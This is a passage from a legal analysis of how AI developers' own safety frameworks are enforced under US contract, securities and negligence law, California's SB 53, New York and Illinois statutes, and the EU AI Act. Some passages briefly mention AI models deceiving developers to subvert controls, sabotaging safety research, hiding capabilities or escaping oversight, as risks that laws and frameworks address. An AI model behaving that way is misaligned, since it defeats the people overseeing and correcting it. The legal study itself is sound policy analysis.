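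Anthropic has already brought its framework into its dealings with investors. Its November filing on the AI research threshold relied on expectations about future models, so it was partly an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an opinion can still mislead investors if the company does not believe it or omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. US law protects many forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings. Section 11 will apply to Anthropic's statement if it is in the registration statement when that document takes effect.

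OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Florida sued it. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI's registration statement would have to disclose the legal risk from the suit. OpenAI would then have to describe its safety practices more carefully than a blog post requires.

Which company in the group makes a statement also matters. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that under Rule 10b-5 the person who "makes" a statement is the one with ultimate authority over it. If Lab publishes the framework and Parent sells the shares, investors must connect Parent to Lab's statement. This is easy if Parent repeats the promise in its own filing.

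Even a successful claim would compensate investors for a fall in the share price, but not people harmed by the model. A company could also avoid liability by telling investors that it might not follow its framework, which would not make the public any safer.

### Negligence

A person can sue for negligence if the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and harmed them by failing to take that care. They don't need a contract with the defendant or to have read the framework. But courts usually require physical injury or property damage, and are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

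A framework can be evidence of what reasonable care required. If Lab wrote that a test was necessary before release and then skipped it, a jury might conclude that a careful developer would have run the test. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court held that the jury could consider the police department's safety rules as evidence of reasonable care. The rules were not conclusive, because an organisation may hold its staff to a higher standard than the law requires.

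Indiana's Supreme Court put more weight on that last point in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge let the jury treat Wal-Mart's manual as evidence of what the company regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the legal standard was what a reasonable person would do, whatever Wal-Mart believed, and added that companies would have a reason to write weaker rules if ambitious ones could be used against them.

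That concern is serious for AI, because a developer that writes detailed thresholds gives claimants more to use against it than a rival that publishes only general intentions. Courts can reduce the problem by looking at the whole industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radio receivers that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried such receivers. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for failing to take a precaution that its framework never mentioned. Similar frameworks at other companies would help to show that the precaution was practicable.

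A company can also create a duty by taking on a task. Under a rule that many US courts follow, someone who undertakes to provide a service to another, and should recognise that it is needed to protect third parties, must carry it out with reasonable care. If carelessness then leads to physical harm, the injured people can sue in any of three situations:

- The carelessness increased the danger.
- The company had taken over a duty that someone else owed to them.
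- They, or the person receiving the service, relied on the company to do the job.

Suppose that Lab, in the fictional group, tells Sales it will test every model for biological dangers, and Sales drops its own checks. If Lab tests carelessly and a buyer uses the model to injure people, the victims could argue that Sales relied on Lab. A parent can owe a duty of its own for similar reasons if it takes charge of a subsidiary's safety work. A public promise that nobody relied on, about a task the company never started, is a much weaker basis for a claim.

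Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because the injured person has to show that following the framework would probably have prevented the harm, and in many cases a criminal will have caused it directly. OpenAI has raised that point against people suing over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes the company's argument that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

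Courts also normally award compensation for negligence only after the harm has happened. Florida has added a claim for public nuisance partly for this reason. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the public, and a court can order the defendant to remove it. New Mexico won a $567 million order of this kind against Meta, on top of the jury's penalty, according to Tom's Hardware.

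### One promise in three wordings

The wording of a promise can matter as much as the choice of legal route. Suppose that Lab's framework contains one of these sentences:

- **An aspiration:** "We aim to lead the industry in preventing biological misuse."
- **A statement of present practice:** "We test every model for biological misuse before release."
- **A conditional commitment:** "If a model passes our biological threshold, we will not release it until our safeguards are in place."

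Lab then skips the tests on a new model and releases it through Sales. The model is past the threshold, and the safeguards are unfinished. A criminal uses the model to make a toxin that injures several people.

| Route | Aspiration | Present practice | Conditional commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Too vague to enforce, even if a contract includes it | No contract from publication alone; a clear breach if a customer's contract includes it | The same, but the customer must also prove that the model had passed the threshold |
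| Deception | Probably puffery, unless Lab was making no effort at all | The strongest case, because the statement was false on the day of release | Possible if Lab knew the model had passed or never meant to keep the promise; otherwise harder |
| Securities | Probably puffery | Strong if investors would have cared and, under Rule 10b-5, Lab knew or was reckless | Depends on what Lab knew and what warnings it gave; the protection for forecasts may apply outside an initial public offering |
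| Negligence | Little help in deciding what care was reasonable | Good evidence that testing was practicable, and perhaps a task that Lab had taken on | Good evidence that Lab saw the danger, though the injured people must prove that the safeguards would have helped |

The conditional commitment is the easiest of the three for Lab to escape, although it is the only one that promises to hold a dangerous model back. Lab never tested the model, so it can say that it had no reason to think the threshold had been passed. If the framework lets Lab decide whether the threshold has been passed, as Anthropic's lets Anthropic, Lab may even argue that the condition was never met. Adding the statement about testing to the conditional commitment would close this gap, because Lab could then avoid its duty to hold the model back only by breaking its promise to test.

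The word "we" is also ambiguous. If Overseas had released the untested model, Lab could say that "we" meant only Lab. If the sentence began "Every company in our group tests" instead, Lab could not make that argument and would be exposed to a claim like the one against Nike.

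## How do US state laws make developers follow their own frameworks?

Under general law, enforcing a framework requires a contract, a misled customer, an investor with a loss or an injured person. California removed that requirement for the largest developers with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which makes it a violation of state law for them to break their own frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can evaluate, monitor and enforce.

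### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires only large frontier developers to have a framework. A *frontier developer* is a person, including a company, that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

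Each of them must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
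5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that it actually does these things
10. managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Most of the harms in Florida's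 suit against OpenAI fall outside that definition.

The words "comply with" create the new duty. Suppose Lab, in the fictional group, is a large frontier developer that promises in its framework to test every model for biological misuse before release. If Lab skips the tests, the attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that any customer read the promise or that anyone was harmed.

Under general law, Lab could escape its conditional promise by not testing its model. The second item on the list also helps with this problem, because SB 53 requires Lab's framework to describe how Lab assesses its thresholds. If the framework promises an assessment and Lab skips it, Lab is in breach whatever the result would have been.

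### Changes and false statements

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It doesn't need anyone's approval or have to warn the public in advance. On a literal reading, Lab could delete a promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. The wording also allows the attorney general to argue that Lab must comply with the framework it has published, so the old promise binds it until the new text is public.

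SB 53 also bans large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It bans all frontier developers from making such statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Neither ban covers a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

That exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework might avoid a penalty for saying it complied but still owe one for failing to comply.

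The ban on false statements about managing risk is wider than the duty to follow the framework. Anthropic, for example, would not violate SB 53 merely by departing from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, but it probably would if it knowingly told the public that it had followed that policy when it had not.

### The penalty

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to false statements, missing documents and unreported incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether ten skipped tests on one model would count once or ten times.

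The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies concerned. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, and $1 million is 0.005% of $20 billion. OpenAI took in less than the annualised figure during 2025, because that figure projects a recent month over a whole year, but even if its revenue were only $10 billion, the maximum penalty would be 0.01% of it.

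Legislators had considered much larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for repeat offences. If that computing power had cost $500 million, a first penalty could have reached $50 million. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop the conduct, which the penalty section of SB 53 does not.

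### How the attorney general would find out

Breaches of a framework usually happen inside the company, so its employees are the most likely witnesses. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

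Other employees in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, points out in its comparison of frontier AI laws. That law protects people who report a breach of any state or federal statute. An engineer at a large developer who reported a skipped safety test in 2025 might have been reporting only a departure from company policy, but since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the same report has concerned a possible violation of state law.

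A safety employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue the developer. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can award legal fees, and it can issue temporary orders while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, even though an outside specialist who tests models on contract may see the same failures as staff.

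The state also receives information from the developers themselves:

- With each new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.
- A frontier developer of any size reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

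Commentators disagree over whether SB 53 provides for verification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that the act trusts companies to design their own practices and empowers government bodies to check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

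The statute supports the critics on this point. It requires no audits and grants no power of routine inspection, and developers write most of the reports about themselves. The attorney general has a general power to subpoena documents but needs some reason to use it. A breach that no employee reports and no outsider notices could easily go unpunished.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act of March 2026 instead follows the approach of California's SB 53. METR describes the two laws as very similar, except that the RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports.

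Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. National Law Review calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of developers' safety practices.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, with an independent audit every year |
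| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

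Some of Illinois's duties take effect before its framework requirement. From 1 January 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, and the ban on false statements starts the same day. METR and National Law Review give the same dates for frameworks and audits but differ on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. National Law Review dates these to 2028, while METR's account implies they begin in 2027.

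The Illinois audit must mainly determine whether the developer substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and transparency reports. METR explains that the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. The auditor must understand frontier safety, follow accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings.

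The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can insist on precautions such as having the auditor read documents on its premises. The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the requirements, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version along with a summary, and to send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both may ask for access to the full report. A developer that fails to obtain an audit is in violation of the law.

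In California, an earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have started in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but later amendments removed them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

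That framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have extra safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The watchdog, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. There, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards applied when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

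The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the framework set one condition or two, and about whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the second, long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule it out, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

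Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, also rejected OpenAI's reading. He wrote that, based on the relevant documents, the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's concession helps both sides. It suggests that the second condition was not clear from the framework's text, so outside readers had good reason to expect the safeguards. But if the wording could reasonably be read either way, a court might hesitate to punish OpenAI for choosing one reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but an ambiguous law that imposes a penalty in the defendant's favor. Either approach is arguable under SB 53, because the company writes its own framework and the statute penalizes violations of it. OpenAI's public statement that it had complied is easier to defend, because the good-faith exception would probably cover it.

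OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by writing the second condition into its framework before the release. The Midas Project would then have had a much weaker claim under SB 53, even though the model would have had the same safeguards.

### What the attorney general did next

In February, a representative of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The department's public steps against OpenAI since then have concerned other events. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face. At the end of September he served a subpoena, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI told CBS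 News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. These claims rest on general law, which Florida and other states have also used.

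The attack may not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack is not known to have injured anyone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

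Bonta could still use SB 53 if OpenAI's documents show that it broke its framework. California's unfair competition law bans "unlawful" business practices, and courts let the attorney general base a claim under that law on the breach of another statute. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law. He could make the untested argument that breaking a framework is an unlawful practice and ask for a court order to stop it, which would matter more to OpenAI than a $1 million penalty.

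### Does the law reward thin promises?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires a company to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Assembly committee made a similar point before the bill passed, writing that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

Penalties for breaking a framework can encourage developers to write vague ones. For example, one developer might promise to run four named tests before every release and to hold back any model that fails one, while another promises "appropriate testing, informed by expert judgement". If both run only two tests and release the model, the first has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, but the second can say that it considered two tests appropriate. A lawyer advising a third company would tell it to copy the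 second framework. Indiana's Supreme Court had the same worry about Wal-Mart's safety manual, and SB 53 adds to that worry because a developer risks a penalty as well as a lawsuit.

Anthropic's compliance framework, which Calvin criticised as weaker than the company's voluntary policy, is some evidence that developers respond in this way. Anthropic is only one company, and it kept the voluntary policy, but some of that policy's most demanding language falls outside the duty to comply.

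A legislature could avoid the problem by setting its own standard. SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act would both have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever its developer had promised. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of large systems and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. John Bailey defends the approach that replaced it in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

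The state laws limit a developer's discretion over its framework, which has to cover all ten matters, including internal use and the security of model weights. If it left out thresholds, the attorney general could seek a penalty for failure to publish a compliant document. It is less clear what happens if the framework mentions every topic but says almost nothing about each. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices that California still has to make, despite their close ties to the law. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the group whose recommendations SB 53 implements and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives incident reports.

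Publication also puts some pressure on developers. The Midas Project was able to bring its complaint because it could compare the Preparedness Framework with OpenAI's account of the release. Customers, journalists and rivals can make similar comparisons, and a developer with an obviously empty framework might lose business or prompt stricter legislation. However, a developer may redact the published text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it explains the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

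Illinois's audits will help most when a framework is specific. An auditor could easily check whether the first developer ran its four tests, but could hardly find that the second had failed to do "appropriate" testing. The auditor would also have to take a position on disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the developer relies on its own reading of an unclear rule. Repeated findings on such disputes could push a developer to write more clearly, but could not make it promise more.

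Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 as a whole with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. It calls the regime foundational but limited.

### Could federal law override the state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law pre-empting it, and all three state laws remained on the statute books.

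The federal government had tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. The order did not repeal any state law, because a president has no power to do so.

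Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes later attempts to block state AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act, which covered a much wider range of AI systems than SB 53. Colorado had already replaced that act in May, before any court ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department, so there was no decision to help predict whether SB 53 would survive a challenge.

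Federal pressure has worked better on bills that states had not yet passed. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, the White House told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

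In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal frontier AI law, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended certain state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so sweeping. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in Washington on 1 December at which the Utah bill's author, Doug Fiefia, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted a consistent national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive to follow, particularly for smaller businesses.

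In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would prevent states from adding "new substantive obligations" that make AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Those areas cover most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

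The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Trahan's approach may have better prospects than a complete ban on state rules. Under a federal minimum, someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". If a state required quicker incident reports but a less detailed framework than the federal law, a developer could ask a court to strike down part or all of the state law.

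## What force does a framework have under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that offer their models in the European Union, and a US federal law that overrode the state statutes would not affect it. The act does not explicitly require developers to write a safety framework. That commitment is in a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the act's duties. A framework therefore has less direct force in the EU than in California, where breaking it is itself a violation. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, has stronger powers than California's attorney general. It can demand access to a model, have the model withdrawn from the market and issue a decision that makes a company's promise binding.

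### The duties in Article 55

The act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. It places extra duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider is, broadly, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, though in a corporate group it can be hard to tell which company that is.

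Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the act with the amendments that took effect in July 2026. Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it
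- record serious incidents and report them to the regulator without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties apply whatever the provider has promised. A developer that writes "appropriate testing" into its framework has the same duty to reduce risk as one that names four tests, so vague drafting helps it less than it would in California. However, Article 55 sets no limit on how much risk may remain, so the Commission would have to prove that a provider's measures were inadequate by the standards of a new and fast-changing field.

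The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What signatories of the Code must do

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models.

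A provider that signs the safety and security chapter commits itself to:

- write a state-of-the-art framework that sets levels of risk, describes the safeguards each level needs and assigns responsibility within the company
- give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it, and do the same with every update
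- carry out the processes and measures described in the framework
- review at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it
- go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable

The signatory sets and applies the criteria for acceptable risk, so its promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on its own judgement, as Anthropic's does. It can change its framework without anyone's consent, as long as it records what it changed and why. The public may see less than in California, because a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

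Signing the Code is voluntary, and no article of the act makes breaking a framework an offence. If Lab, in the fictional group, signs and then skips a promised test, the Commission would probably have to show that Lab also infringed Article 55. The broken promise would still be strong evidence, because Lab chose the framework as its means of compliance and would need to explain how it had controlled the risk without the test. Article 89 also allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers adhere to codes of practice, and the Commission stated in its July 2025 guidelines that its enforcement against signatories will focus on monitoring that adherence.

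Most large developers have signed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, but for a safety framework its position is the same as that of the companies that signed every chapter.

Meta has not signed the Code, so it does not have to follow the Code's deadlines and formats. It has the same duties under Article 55 as signatories, but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta could use its own framework for this. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a provider that has not signed compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information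 and for access to its models.

### Receipt, adequacy and approval

A regulator has not necessarily accepted a safety framework's content when a developer tells customers that the EU has the framework or that the framework follows an approved code.

The AI Office receives signatories' frameworks but does not approve them. It can ask questions about a framework and use it as evidence later. It has no deadline for objecting, and its silence does not amount to consent.

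In an adequacy assessment, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, examine whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They confirmed in August 2025 that it was an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that they have since done the same for a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. They did not decide in either case whether any one company's safeguards were good enough.

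The act contains no procedure for approving a single company's framework, that is, for formally deciding that its thresholds, tests and safeguards are acceptable. The nearest equivalent is a decision under Article 93(3), which can make binding only the commitments a provider offers in response to a particular risk. Privacy law does have a procedure for approving a company's own rules, which are known as binding corporate rules.

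### Why the Commission can no longer give the Code general validity

As originally adopted, Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure, and give it "general validity within the Union". The AI Act did not define "general validity". EU privacy law uses the term for codes of conduct that the Commission extends across the EU, but companies still choose whether to join them. General validity would therefore have raised the Code's status without clearly binding Meta or any other company that declined to sign.

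The EU closed this question in July 2026, when it removed the power through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new Article 56(6) only requires the Commission to assess and monitor codes and publish its assessment (Council of the EU, 2026). The recitals, which explain the reasons for the amendments, describe codes as having "limited legal effect" and state that following one does not create a presumption of conformity, under which a regulator starts by assuming that a company complies. A company can get that presumption only by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

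Articles 55 and 89 still refer to an "approved" code, although the amendments removed the power to approve one by implementing act. The recitals address this by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, the Commission can still set common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules would bind every provider, including those that never signed the Code. The Code was ready in time and passed its assessment, so the Commission could use this power only if it later reversed that assessment. A provider might then argue that the power expired in August 2025, because the wording doesn't make clear whether that date applies to both conditions.

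### From an evaluation to a binding commitment

Article 93(3) allows the Commission to turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty (European Commission, *Article 93*). It applies if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, during a structured dialogue, to implement mitigation measures that address a systemic risk at EU level. A structured dialogue is a formal discussion that the AI Office may open before the Commission requests a measure. The Commission may then adopt a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

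Commitments become binding under Article 93(3) only if the provider offers them and the Commission accepts them. The provider benefits because the case ends, and the Commission benefits because the provider can no longer drop the commitments by removing them from its website.

A case would usually develop in this order:

1. **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents or answers from the provider.
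2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or send independent experts under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code.
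3. **Dialogue.** The AI Office may open the structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments.
4. **Commitments or a measure.** The Commission accepts the offer by decision or requests a measure. It can ask the provider to mitigate the risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fine.** The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, hears its reply and then decides.

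The Commission can skip stages. For example, if a provider refuses to answer questions, the Commission can begin proceedings for a fine without first seeking commitments. Although the fourth stage is called a request, a provider that ignores a requested measure risks a fine.

### The fine, and a gap in Article 101

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

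The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the article lists four grounds:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the act
- failing to answer a request for documents or information, or answering it misleadingly
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment that the Commission has made binding as a ground for a fine. It mentions such commitments only as a factor the Commission must consider when setting the amount of a fine. The Commission could argue that a provider that breaks one has infringed the act, because the commitment is binding under Article 93(3). The provider would reply that it had not disobeyed a "requested" measure, because it had offered the commitment itself, and that penalties need a clear legal basis.

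The 2026 amendments strengthen the provider's reply. They created a second procedure for commitments, which applies to certain finished AI systems, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. For those systems, Article 75c expressly allows a fine for breaking a binding commitment, as well as periodic penalty payments, which build up for each day the breach continues. Article 75b lets the AI Office reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change materially, or the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information. EU legislators added these provisions for AI systems but left the procedure for models unchanged, so a court might conclude that they meant the two to differ.

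The Commission could get around the gap by proving a breach of Article 55 directly, or by requesting that the provider withdraw the model and fining it if it refuses. Both routes take longer than proving that the provider broke a specific promise. The Commission could also face an argument that its earlier decision had declared the case closed.

### What earlier commitments decisions show

EU competition law has allowed commitments decisions since 2004. The Commission tells a company its concerns, the company offers to change its conduct, and the Commission asks competitors and customers for comments before it makes the offer binding. The company doesn't have to admit that it broke the law. The Digital Services Act (DSA) contains a similar procedure for the largest online platforms and search engines.

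| | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act, certain AI systems | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the commitments | Meet the Commission's competition concerns | Ensure compliance with the DSA | Ensure compliance with the AI Act | Mitigate a systemic risk |
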